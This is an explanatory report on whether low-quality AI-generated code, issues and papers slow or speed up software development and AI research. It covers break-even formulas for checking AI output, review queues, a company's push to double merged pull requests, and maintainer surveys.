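# Whether low-quality AI output slows or speeds up AI research and software development

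## What the question is about

AI systems produce computer code, bug reports and research papers faster than people can check them. Much of this work is useful, but some of it is low-quality output that programmers usually call slop, meaning work that looks finished but is wrong, unneeded, or takes others more effort to check than it took to make. Software developers and forecasters of AI progress disagree about how much slop slows AI research and software development. Reviewing worthless contributions leaves experts less time for other work, but the tools that produce them also save their users a great deal of time.

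In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a thread on a forum run by the software company Modular, a contributor describes adding two functions that capitalize text. Writing them by hand, with tests, would take about an hour, while asking an AI tool for them and looking over the result would take about five minutes. The contributor had not known of a December 2023 discussion that bore on whether the project wanted such functions. The AI tool would save the contributor about 55 minutes, but someone else would still have to read the code and decide whether to accept it. In *The Slopocalypse*, acervoni estimates that requesting a change from an AI tool takes sixty seconds and reviewing it carefully takes an hour. Saffron (2025), who helps run the widely used forum software Discourse, puts the split at a few minutes against many hours or even days in *Your vibe coded slop PR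 is not welcome*. These figures are impressions from people who do this work, and none of them timed both the making and the reviewing of a single change.

### How a change gets into a program

A program consists of text files, which its developers keep in a shared store called a repository, often on the website GitHub. To change the program, someone edits a copy of the files and submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's developers can accept or reject. They can see the old and new text side by side, as with a suggested edit in a shared document. Accepting the proposal is called merging, and it makes the change part of the official version that people download.

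Maintainers decide what to merge. In an open-source project, anyone may read the code and propose changes, so maintainers, many of them volunteers, often review code from strangers. In a company, colleagues review one another's code.

Review comes before the decision to accept a change. Automatic tests run first and catch some errors. A person then has to work out what the change is for, whether it works in situations the tests don't cover, whether it fits the rest of the program, and who will repair it if it breaks later. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, distinguishes the correctness of a change from its "reviewability", which is roughly whether it comes with enough explanation, evidence and human follow-up to be worth a reviewer's time. A correct change with no explanation can be harder to judge than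 an incomplete one whose author says what is missing. When code is generated, a reviewer can no longer assume that whoever submitted it understands it.

Many pull requests never get the hour of attention in acervoni's example. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests in popular repositories by AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. For 84% of them, the record showed either no review or review by other agents only. The true share that no human looked at is probably lower, because maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment. Agents' pull requests are also merged faster on average than those of humans, according to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), perhaps because people give agents narrower tasks. It is unsettled whether agents increase or reduce review effort. *3100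 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of the same dataset reach opposite results, depending on which agents and repositories they include. A project can always save the hour by checking less, but it then risks faults surfacing later.

### Two ways to define low-quality output

Slop has no agreed definition. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) found no definition precise enough to measure it. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) describe it by the features it typically has: it looks competent but has little substance, it takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and it is suited to mass production.

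Most shorter definitions look either at the work or at what it does to the people who receive it. The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster, whose definition Willison reproduces on his weblog about software and AI, looks at the work: slop is digital content of low quality, usually made in quantity with AI. Willison also quotes a social media user who looks at the imbalance of effort, and for whom slop is whatever takes people more effort to consume than it took to produce. (The effort that Kommers and colleagues have in mind is a different one. They compare making something with AI to making it without, and leave the reader's labour out.)

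The two definitions differ on a patch (a small change to code) that is correct but solves a problem nobody has. Something close to this happened at tldraw, a company that makes drawing software. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026), who heads the company, describes a script he wrote that had an AI model turn his hasty notes into well-formed issues, the public notices in which a project records bugs and feature requests. When a note had too little detail, the model sometimes made up a bug. Outsiders then used their own AI tools on the issue and sent tldraw tidy pull requests for what Ruiz calls "a problem we didn't have".

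Suppose one of these patches had done exactly what the issue asked and passed every test. If quality means correctness, the patch would not count as slop under the dictionary definition. If quality includes usefulness, it would, but then nobody can judge a patch's quality without knowing the project and what its users need. Willison's own definition, content that is both unrequested and unreviewed, would not cover the patch, because it answered a public request, even though the request was nonsense.

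If slop is defined by an imbalance of effort between reviewer and contributor, the same patch can be slop for one reviewer and a minor nuisance for another. A reviewer who spends an hour finding out that the bug never existed has put in more effort than the contributor did, but Ruiz needed only a glance at the linked issue because he had set up the faulty script himself. The definition also covers too much, since a patch that took five minutes to generate may be worth an hour of review if it closes a serious security hole.

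LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for translating code into runnable programs, has a better version of the idea in its policy on AI tools. Under its rule, a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time spent reviewing it. The policy calls contributions that fall short "extractive", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. The flawless patch for an imaginary bug fails this test however quickly someone reviews it, because it has no benefit, while the security patch passes. Outsiders can hardly apply the rule, because the policy acknowledges that nobody can weigh size, complexity and usefulness objectively, and it leaves the decision to the maintainers. All three parts of the definition at the start (wrong, unneeded, too time-consuming to check) are therefore necessary, but a long checking time counts against a piece of work only when its benefit does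 not justify that time.

Error alone is too narrow a test of low quality. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examined 3,225 bug fixes by four AI agents and found that projects had closed 46.41% of them without merging. In a random sample of 306 rejected fixes, 31 were rejected because the implementation was faulty and 76 because they were no longer relevant, for instance because a different pull request had already fixed the bug. This comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they should, since a timer closed 53 of the 76 after nobody had touched them, and a neglected fix may be a bad one. For 151, about half the sample, the researchers could find no clear reason.

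Slop also differs from hallucinations and spam, though people often confuse it with both. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as true. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) observe in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, a study of developers' complaints, that slop can be free of hallucinations and still waste its recipients' time. Spam serves a commercial or criminal purpose, whereas slop can come from someone who wanted to help.

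### Output, throughput and progress

Much of the disagreement about AI and productivity comes from confusing output, throughput and progress. Output is everything people and machines produce, good or bad. Throughput is output per person over a given period, regardless of its value, such as merged pull requests per developer per month. Progress means that software serves its users better, or that researchers have learned something true and useful.

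Output is the easiest to count. OpenAI's coding agent Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests on GitHub within two months of its release, according to earlier research cited in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. That figure includes pull requests that projects later rejected. GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* reports that the number of merged pull requests nearly doubled in a year. This comes closer to measuring throughput, because a person or an automated process accepted each one. But the count covers the whole site, so it also grows when more people join.

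Neither number measures progress. A merged change can be pointless, and a pointless change does modest harm because later developers have to read it, test it and work around it. Programmers sometimes call code a liability for this reason. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) similarly notes that automatically generated issues and pull requests add volume to a project without always improving it. In science, too, more papers need not mean more discoveries.

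### The main positions

Four views come up again and again.

- Checking cancels the gain, because code has become cheap to write while the people able to judge it are as few as before.
- The gain survives the waste, because people who know their project can discard bad output quickly and keep the good.
- Work that is easy to check speeds up, and work that is hard to check does not.
- Better models will remove the problem, either by making fewer mistakes or by taking over the checking.

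The maintainers of Godot (2026), an open-source video game engine, explain most plainly how checking could cancel the gain from AI. They say pull requests now take less effort to make, but each one takes as much work to review as before, and the number of reviewers has stayed the same. Review is now the project's largest bottleneck. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling draws on his experience with more than 300 projects of his own to make a similar complaint, that human reviewers have limited resources. Later progress has undercut his further claim that models have stopped improving.

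Ruiz's example offers evidence for the view that AI tools still speed up software development despite low-quality output. He decided to close pull requests from outsiders automatically, yet he writes code with AI tools himself and expects his team to do the same. He doubts the value of code from people who don't know the project, now that writing the code is the easy part.

LLVM's policy illustrates the view that whether AI output slows or speeds up work depends on how easy it is to check. One of the policy's examples of good practice is a pull request that comes with a proof from Alive2, a program that checks whether an optimisation preserves the meaning of code. With such a proof, it hardly matters who or what wrote the change. But no comparable tool exists for most questions about software, including whether anybody wants the change.

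The optimism about better models rests partly on economics. Soohoon Choi, whom Willison quotes, argues that good code is cheaper to generate and maintain, so competition between AI companies will favour models that write it. There is also evidence that models are becoming more capable. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown security flaws in open-source libraries in initial testing. But it warned that the improvement could add to maintainers' burden. Unlike a bogus flaw, a genuine one needs someone to confirm and repair it.

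These views are more compatible than their supporters tend to think. Checking AI output may well cancel the whole gain in a volunteer project that gets large numbers of patches from strangers, while a small team of experts keeps most of it. Supporters still disagree about whether human attention will remain the limit or models will also learn to check reliably.

### Why forecasts of AI progress depend on it

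Many forecasts of AI progress assume that AI systems will speed up the research that produces their successors. Forecasters need to know the net speed-up, which is how much faster useful work gets done once checking, rework and later repair are counted. But AI laboratories can most easily report their output or throughput. Suppose a laboratory used to merge 100 useful changes a month and now merges 200. If 80 of the additional changes repair earlier mistakes or serve no purpose, useful work has risen by only 20%, although the count has doubled. If a forecaster feeds the doubling into a model in which each generation of AI speeds up the next, the error will grow with each generation.

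The amount of low-quality AI output on the public internet does not show that AI research is overwhelmed by it too. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) describes an AI-generated video, with 186.5 million views, about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white one. No researcher has to check that video before running an experiment. But if an agent inside a laboratory writes a test that scores models wrongly, the team may choose the worse of two training methods and spend weeks of computing time on it. Such output affects the laboratory's work directly, while output that circulates in public affects it only indirectly, for example when the laboratory trains a model on text from the web or relies on open-source software with a hidden fault.

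Most of the public evidence about review comes from open-source projects and applies only partly to laboratories. *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2026) distinguishes review among team members, who have a working relationship to maintain, from review of one-off contributions by strangers, in whom a maintainer may not want to invest. Reviewers in a laboratory mostly review their teammates' work. They can ask a colleague what a change is for, and a colleague who keeps submitting rubbish has a reputation to lose. Slop is therefore probably less of a burden inside a laboratory than in a popular open-source project. It is still a burden, since the complaints that Baltes and colleagues collected include some from employees whose companies had pushed them to use AI tools.

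## When unreliable AI output saves time and when it costs time

Whether an AI tool saves or wastes time doesn't depend only on how often it succeeds. A calculation for a single programming task, using made-up numbers, shows why.

### The break-even point

Suppose a programmer needs h minutes to do the task by hand. Getting an attempt from an AI tool takes g minutes, including the time to write the request, and checking the attempt takes r minutes. The attempt is acceptable with probability p. If it isn't, the programmer throws it away and does the task by hand. Averaged over many such tasks, the time needed is

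g + r + (1 − p) × h.

The programmer pays for generation and checking every time, but for manual work only when the attempt fails. Without the tool the task takes h minutes, so the tool saves time only if

g + r < p × h.

Let h be 60 minutes, g 5 and r 15. If half the attempts are acceptable, the average is 5 + 15 + 30 = 50 minutes, ten fewer than by hand. If only 30% are acceptable, the average is 5 + 15 + 42 = 62 minutes, and the programmer would finish sooner without the tool. The tool breaks even when one attempt in three is acceptable.

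Whether an AI tool saves its user time depends on how long checking its output takes compared with doing the work by hand. Complaints about slop often compare the cost of checking with the cost of generating instead. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of AI-written misinformation, estimated that fact-checking an article by Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5 cost 13 times as much as generating it, and that for two cheaper models the ratio was above 100. But a higher ratio doesn't necessarily make a tool less useful. Suppose a programmer spends 15 minutes checking code that took five minutes to generate. If generation took five seconds instead, the ratio of checking time to generation time would rise from 3 to 180, but the programmer would be better off.

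OpenAI used the same formula in *GDPval* (2025), which compared AI models with experienced professionals. On a set of 220 tasks, the professionals took 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's work took 109. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the professionals, and graders preferred it to the human version 39% of the time. After adding the time to review all the work and redo by hand the outputs that graders did not prefer, the speed-up was only 1.12 times. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5% of comparisons and slowed the work to 0.87 times the professionals' unaided speed. On these figures, a model saves time only if it wins more than about 28% of comparisons.

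These results are for 2025 models, and they probably understate how useful even those were, because the formula counts work as a failure unless it beats the professional's. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker. But the calculation doesn't account for serious mistakes that a reviewer misses.

### Faults that slip through

Suppose the programmer overlooks a faulty attempt with probability m, and each overlooked fault costs d minutes later. The average time becomes

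g + r + (1 − p) × [(1 − m) × h + m × d].

Suppose p is 0.5, m is 0.2 and d is 180 minutes. Half the attempts are faulty. The programmer catches four out of five of these and redoes them by hand, which adds an average of 24 minutes per task. The faults the programmer misses affect one task in ten and add an average of 18 minutes per task. The total is 62 minutes, so using the AI now loses two minutes per task instead of saving ten.

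The programmer may well not notice, because the task takes 44 minutes on average before handover. That is less than the 50 minutes it takes with perfect checking, since each missed fault saves the programmer an hour of manual work that day.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes a way to report such trade-offs without having to guess the later cost. One divides the time saved by the number of additional faults that get through. In the illustration, the tool saves 16 minutes and lets through 0.1 faults per task, so it pays only if a fault costs less than 160 minutes. (This assumes that work done by hand has no faults.)

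Lijo applies the method to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly and gave it to consultants. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some instruction in using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. At those rates, AI saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, which seems optimistic for advice that a client might act on.

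Programmers can also choose how long to check, and longer checks miss fewer faults. Lijo models checking as a search in which each minute is less likely to find a fault than the one before. A sensible checker stops when another minute is no longer worthwhile. If finding a fault takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and undoing a missed one takes ten hours, the checker will let faults through in about 0.85% of tasks. This figure is the same whether the AI is wrong 5% or 50% of the time, because a checker who knows the AI is bad checks for longer. Better AI then makes the work faster but no more reliable, until its error rate drops below 0.85% and checking stops being worthwhile. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find faults, and the figure varies under other assumptions.

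### What a better AI model changes

A better AI model raises p and may lower g. In the illustration with missed faults, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the average time from 62 minutes to 28, while instant generation would save only five minutes. Even a perfect, instant model would leave 15 minutes of checking, so the task could get at most four times faster. By the same reasoning, Lijo puts the maximum speedup for GPT-5 in OpenAI's study at about 3.6 times.

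The programmer can get past this ceiling by not checking. At p = 0.5 that would be a bad idea, because the faults would bring the average to 95 minutes. At p = 0.9 the average is 23 minutes without checking and 28 minutes with it. But the programmer has to know that the model is this good. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 checked drafts without a fault to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.85%.

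Better models could also make mistakes that are harder to spot. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the share of faults that go undetected rises from 20% to 60%, the average falls only from 62 minutes to 60. If that share stayed at 20%, the average would fall to 45 minutes. However, *LLM verification* (2025) suggests that language models may be better at refereeing papers than at writing them, in which case they would lower r as well, but this is a conjecture without measurements.

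### When one person submits and another reviews

The calculation so far assumes that one person does all the work. In an open-source project, the submitter spends g and the reviewer spends r. Suppose an accepted change is worth 60 minutes of effort to the submitter and another 60 to the project, and that the project simply closes the pull requests it doesn't want. Submitting is then worthwhile if p is above 5/60, or about 8%, but reviewing is worthwhile for the project only if p is above 15/60, or 25%. At p = 0.1, the submitter comes out slightly ahead, while maintainers spend 150 minutes reviewing for every change they accept.

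When submitters had to write the code themselves, few would have spent an hour on a submission with a one-in-ten chance of success. The effort required kept weak submissions away without taking up the maintainers' time.

In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) uses a mathematical model of scientific peer review to study the loss of this filter. Researchers know how good their work is, but the journal's editor sees only how ambitious it is. Ambitious papers are harder for weaker researchers to produce, so the editor can infer something about quality from ambition. As AI makes papers easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones. To keep telling them apart, the editor has to demand ever broader papers, which take longer to review. Achim proves that beyond some point, making papers easier to produce can no longer increase verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if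 the editor makes the best possible decisions. Reviewers in the model volunteer time according to how much it contributes to science, so beyond that point they may volunteer less.

In Achim's model, making papers easier to produce can reduce verified knowledge only because the editor can't observe their quality directly. The proof doesn't show whether any real journal has reached the point where this happens. Even if less knowledge is verified, society could still gain overall because researchers spend less effort producing papers.

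*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a similar conflict that can arise between employers and employees. Its cost formula closely resembles the one above, but success matters more to the employer than to the worker. In the paper's main numerical example, where no one is lazy or misinformed, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. If a worker who is poor at spotting AI errors delegates without checking, the additional failures lose the worker 1.4 points and the employer 2.6. If doing the task by hand would have taken 2.5 points of effort, the worker still gains 1.1 points overall by delegating. The employer, for whom that effort counts only 30% as much, loses 1.85 points overall.

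Huang and colleagues also find that a slight difference in the ability to spot errors can switch a worker from checking carefully to not checking at all. Lijo saw a similar abrupt switch in an experiment with an AI reviewer. The reviewer checked nothing in three quarters of its runs when told that 2% of drafts contained an error, but it checked every line in every run when told that 10% did. The instructions stated the price of a check and of a missed error, which human reviewers rarely know, so the AI reviewer could work out when checking was worthwhile.

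The imbalance grows with the number of people who have to check the same work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author only has to make an argument clear once, while every later reader has to verify it again. If ten minutes of additional explanation save each of five readers three minutes, the group saves five minutes overall, but the author loses ten. Reviewers can return some of this work to the submitter by requiring what Rahman and colleagues call reviewability, which also includes a limited scope and a person who takes responsibility for the change.

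A submission fee could also close the gap. In the illustration, a fee worth ten minutes of effort would raise the submitter's threshold from 8% to 25%, the same as the project's. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found that 113 of 500 economics journals charge a fee. But authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal, so fees reduce total reviewing only if authors give up sooner or choose journals that ask for fewer referee reports. Fees might work better for software, since a patch written for one project is usually useless to another, but they would also discourage volunteers.

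Quotas are the main alternative. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) explains that quotas make authors choose their best work. However, they also hold back someone who has several good papers. Fees avoid this problem but can price some authors out.

### When reviews pile up

Checking also causes delays, because work has to wait for a reviewer. Suppose a team can review ten pull requests a day, and that both arrivals and review times vary at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average number of days from submission to decision is

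1 / (capacity − arrivals).

The average wait is half a day with eight arrivals a day and two days with 9.5, so 19% more submissions make the wait four times as long. At ten arrivals a day the queue grows without limit, even though the team could just about keep up on average, because reviewers can't use idle hours from quiet days to catch up on busy ones.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general version to compare a team that works by hand with one that checks AI drafts. In their example, a manual task takes about an hour. An AI draft takes half an hour to check, but 15% of drafts come back later and need another two hours and 20 minutes on average. AI therefore reduces the average work per task to 51 minutes. But if one task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a wait of 42 minutes before work begins with AI, compared with 33 minutes without it,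 because the occasional long repair delays every task behind it. The total time from arrival to completion is about 93 minutes either way. When the manual team is close to capacity, AI shortens the wait.

The comparison assumes that the number of tasks stays the same. At 51 minutes per task instead of 60, the team can handle about 18% more tasks. But if AI also makes tasks so easy to submit that their number rises by more than 18%, a team that was already at its limit will fall further behind than before.

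Overloaded reviewers also check less. Bartolucci and Vivo find that it is rational to let more drafts through unread when the queue is long, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one of their examples, an increase in risky drafts raises the error risk below which reviewers skip a draft from 11% to 33%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar danger for the whole economy, where more computing power makes tasks cheaper to automate but the cost of checking depends on human experience and on how long mistakes take to show. According to MIT Sloan's summary of that work, code that nobody has time to audit often "ships anyway."

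A team that insists on checking everything has to turn work away. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that if submissions grow by a fixed percentage while review capacity stays the same, the share that can enter the review queue must fall towards zero. If submissions start at ten a day and double every year, the team above can review only one in eight after three years. Generating more attempts doesn't help, because with ten reviews a day and p = 0.3, the team still gets only three acceptable changes a day. *NOVA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for scientific discovery by AI when checking takes far more resources than generating.

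### Relaxing the assumptions

The basic calculation assumes that the programmer makes one attempt, reads it, and starts from scratch if it fails. Other ways of working can save time where this one loses it. The table shows how they change the 62 minutes at p = 0.3, assuming that reviewers catch every fault and each attempt has the same independent chance of success.

| Way of working | Average minutes |
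|---|---|
| By hand, without AI | 60 |
| One attempt, then by hand | 62 |
| New attempts until one is acceptable | 67 |
| One attempt, with 20 minutes of repair if it is faulty | 34 |
| Automatic tests discard half the faulty attempts before review | 55 |
| Four attempts at once, read one by one, then by hand | 57 |
| Four attempts at once, of which software always picks an acceptable one if there is one | 34 |

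The time an AI tool saves depends heavily on how quickly **faulty attempts** can be repaired. If repairs take only 20 minutes, the tool saves time even when every attempt is faulty. Lijo includes repairs in OpenAI's calculation and finds that GPT-5's speed-up could be anywhere between 1.12 and 3.56, depending on how much work a failed draft needs. Repair can also take longer than starting again, especially in unfamiliar code, and a programmer may realise this too late.

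**Repeated attempts** have the same break-even point as a single one. *The Futzing Fraction* (2025), a blog post by a programmer, divides the time for one round of prompting, waiting and checking by the probability of success, and compares the result with the time the task takes by hand. Repetition increases the gain above the break-even point and increases the loss below it. In OpenAI's figures, for example, repetition raised GPT-5's speed-up from 1.12 to 1.39 but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.87 to 0.46. In practice attempts aren't independent, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge may fail every time.

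**Parallel attempts** help most when software can sort them before a person looks. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) studies screening many candidates with little effort and examining only the most promising. In the table, perfect sorting cuts the time from 57 minutes to 34. With real screening, the time falls between those two figures, or screening makes things worse if it discards good attempts.

**Automatic tests** matter most where they can replace human checking. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given 2,000-digit number. Finding them is practically impossible, but a computer can check an answer in a split second. If checking took no time, the programmer in the illustration would break even at p = 8%. Most tests are less conclusive. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* describes a method for such cases that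 accepts or rejects an answer when a quick check gives a clear enough result, and otherwise runs a more demanding one. The method keeps both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections below limits the user sets.

Automatic checking also adds computing costs. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent that verified each of its own steps cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much to run as one that verified none. Verifying 15% of the steps would have broken even only if it had made the agent's runs 22% shorter, and the largest reduction observed was 19%. A company may still be willing to pay for the extra computing if checking saves enough of a programmer's time.

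**Work that nobody would otherwise have done** needs a different comparison, because the tool saves no manual work. Suppose a feature is worth v minutes of effort and the programmer drops it if the attempt fails. At p = 0.5, the feature is worth attempting if v is above 40. Features worth between 40 and 60 minutes are a gain, since they weren't worth an hour of manual work but are worth trying with AI. Features worth less than 40 minutes are a loss, although a naive count would record an hour saved for each success.

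An article published by O'Reilly discusses Anthropic's finding that 27% of AI-assisted work wouldn't have happened otherwise. Some of that work is valuable, such as documentation that people had never got round to writing, but some had gone undone because it wasn't important, and it still takes reviewers' time. If someone else does the reviewing, the person who requests such a feature spends only five of the 20 minutes each attempt takes, so they will think it worthwhile to request anything that is worth more than ten minutes to them.

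## The cost of review and who bears it

When a company gives its programmers AI coding tools, they produce more, and other people on the same payroll have more to review. If the extra reviewing cancelled out the gain, the company could notice and change its rules. Open-source projects lack this check because the people who submit changes don't bear the burden of reviewing them.

### A company that tried to double its output

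In June 2025, the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what followed, using company records from January 2024 to April 2026 that cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company provided the records but took no part in the analysis.

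Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things also changed at the company over those months, so AI may not have caused all of the increase. Comparing people who used AI with people who didn't would not isolate AI's effect either, because the early users had already been far more productive than their colleagues.

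He and colleagues therefore used staggered difference-in-differences. They compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, and adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, while colleagues who haven't started go from 20 to 22, the developer's output is 1.3 times what it was and the colleagues' is 1.1 times. The estimated effect of AI is the ratio of the two, a rise of about 18%. The method is called "staggered" because developers started in different months. This helps separate the effect of AI from that of the target, which applied to everyone from the same day.

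The main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level, given how much people used the tools by April 2026. Only about 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. This second part is less certain because productive developers may use the tools more. Two stricter methods, which compare each user only with colleagues who had not yet started, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. These methods probably understate the effect because they count the company's steep rise in early 2026 as a change over time unrelated to AI. AI probably raised output substantially, but the size of the gain remains uncertain.

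Engineers can meet a target for pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But none of these checks measures the value of the additional code, so the result is only about throughput.

The gain also depended on the age of the repository. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company had many new repositories and did not limit spending on AI tools.

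Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Output per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same period. Even if AI deserves credit for all the additional pull requests, each one cost about $45 in Claude Code fees alone. An hour of an engineer's time probably costs more than that, so a long review could easily cost more than the code.

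### How the company kept up with reviewing

The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, because it also had more developers. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The table shows how review changed over the study.

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
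| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| People approved it without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Combined with the rise in volume, these shares imply that people did more reviewing in total. The number of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, so careful reading per person hardly increased. The other additional pull requests were approved without comment, reviewed by AI, or both, and the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

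Changes that the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. Programmers who wrote a change by hand could therefore also find that nobody had time to read it, although by the end about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label.

AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, after adjusting for their size. Some of that delay may be because people use AI for harder tasks. Late in the study, the company began letting software approve some changes on its own, which shortened the wait for many of them. The company kept up with the volume of changes largely by having people review a smaller share of them.

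### What a steady revert rate shows

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests, which suggests that thinner review did not let many obvious faults through. The company also merged about the same share of pull requests as before, but this is weaker evidence about quality, because a lenient reviewer merges bad code as readily as good code.

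The steady revert rate is evidence that quality does not collapse when people stop reading every change. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch. Or the human reviews the company dropped may never have caught much, in which case it lost little.

A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. Code that works but is hard to modify rarely gets reverted. Developers can also repair a faulty change with another pull request instead of reverting it. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. They had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they can't tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code. If many were new, part of the increase in pull requests came from repairing AI-written code.

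He and colleagues looked at what developers submitted in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. These submissions were no more likely to be bug fixes than new features, which is evidence against a wave of quick repairs. The test is coarse because it doesn't show whether a fix concerned the same files as the AI-written change. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

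### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. They invited people at random from those who had recently commented on a pull request, so they weren't selecting people who had already complained about AI, but only 9% responded.

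Of those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. Reviewers also reported larger pull requests and more pressure to hurry. One interviewee said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Almost half of reviewers said they now settled more often for a less thorough review than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often.

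Among respondents, 47% said that descriptions lacking the necessary context had become rarer, and 20% said they had become more common. But 49% said they more often met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change, while 26% said this had become less frequent. AI tools can write a good description for someone who doesn't understand the code, so a reviewer learns less about the author from reading it.

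The burden of review seems to fall unevenly. Most of the people Newman and colleagues interviewed were chosen because they reviewed more than almost anyone else. These interviewees complained of repeated mistakes and of authors who passed review comments straight to an AI tool, while survey respondents said that repeated mistakes and ignored comments had become rarer. The researchers suggest that the interviewees' heavier load may partly explain the difference. If so, an average over all reviewers understates the burden on the few senior people who bear most of it.

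Using AI to review code has not clearly solved the problem. Although 82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing, and most of those asked said it made their reviews better and faster, people who used it found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't, and if anything slightly harder. People with the longest queues have the most reason to try AI, so this doesn't show that AI review is useless. But just over half the respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, so a careful reviewer still has to read the code.

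When asked what helped most, respondents favoured measures that return work to the author. The most popular was expecting authors to check their own pull requests before submitting them, followed by a clearer explanation of what the author intended. The study didn't test whether these measures work. A company can at least impose them and count reviewing as part of the job.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that in public GitHub repositories, the share of merged agent pull requests that nobody had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same share as for human pull requests. Developers may have trusted agents too much at first and then grown more careful. But for 40% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. Oversight looks stronger than for human pull requests if that developer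 counts as a reviewer, and weaker if they count as an author checking their own work.

### Volunteers and strangers

Open-source maintainers have less control over what reaches them. In 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, surveyed 234 maintainers and contributors. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, the respondents judged about one in four pull requests to be low-quality or AI-generated, and close to one in three on projects with more than 50 contributors.

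These figures are respondents' estimates and include good work done with AI, so they do not measure slop alone. The difference between large and small projects is still informative. Maintainers of large projects reported the fastest growth in submissions and named burnout as their main worry, whereas those of smaller projects named code quality. A well-known project probably attracts strangers faster than it gains reviewers, even if it has more people to share the load.

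Respondents to the same survey who used AI said that it roughly halved the time they spent writing code and cut their review time by more than 40%. With a 40% cut, a project whose maintainers all used AI could review about two thirds more submissions in the same time. That would not quite have covered the doubled load per reviewer at the company that He and colleagues studied. The savings also shrink on difficult work, and about one in five developers said AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks.

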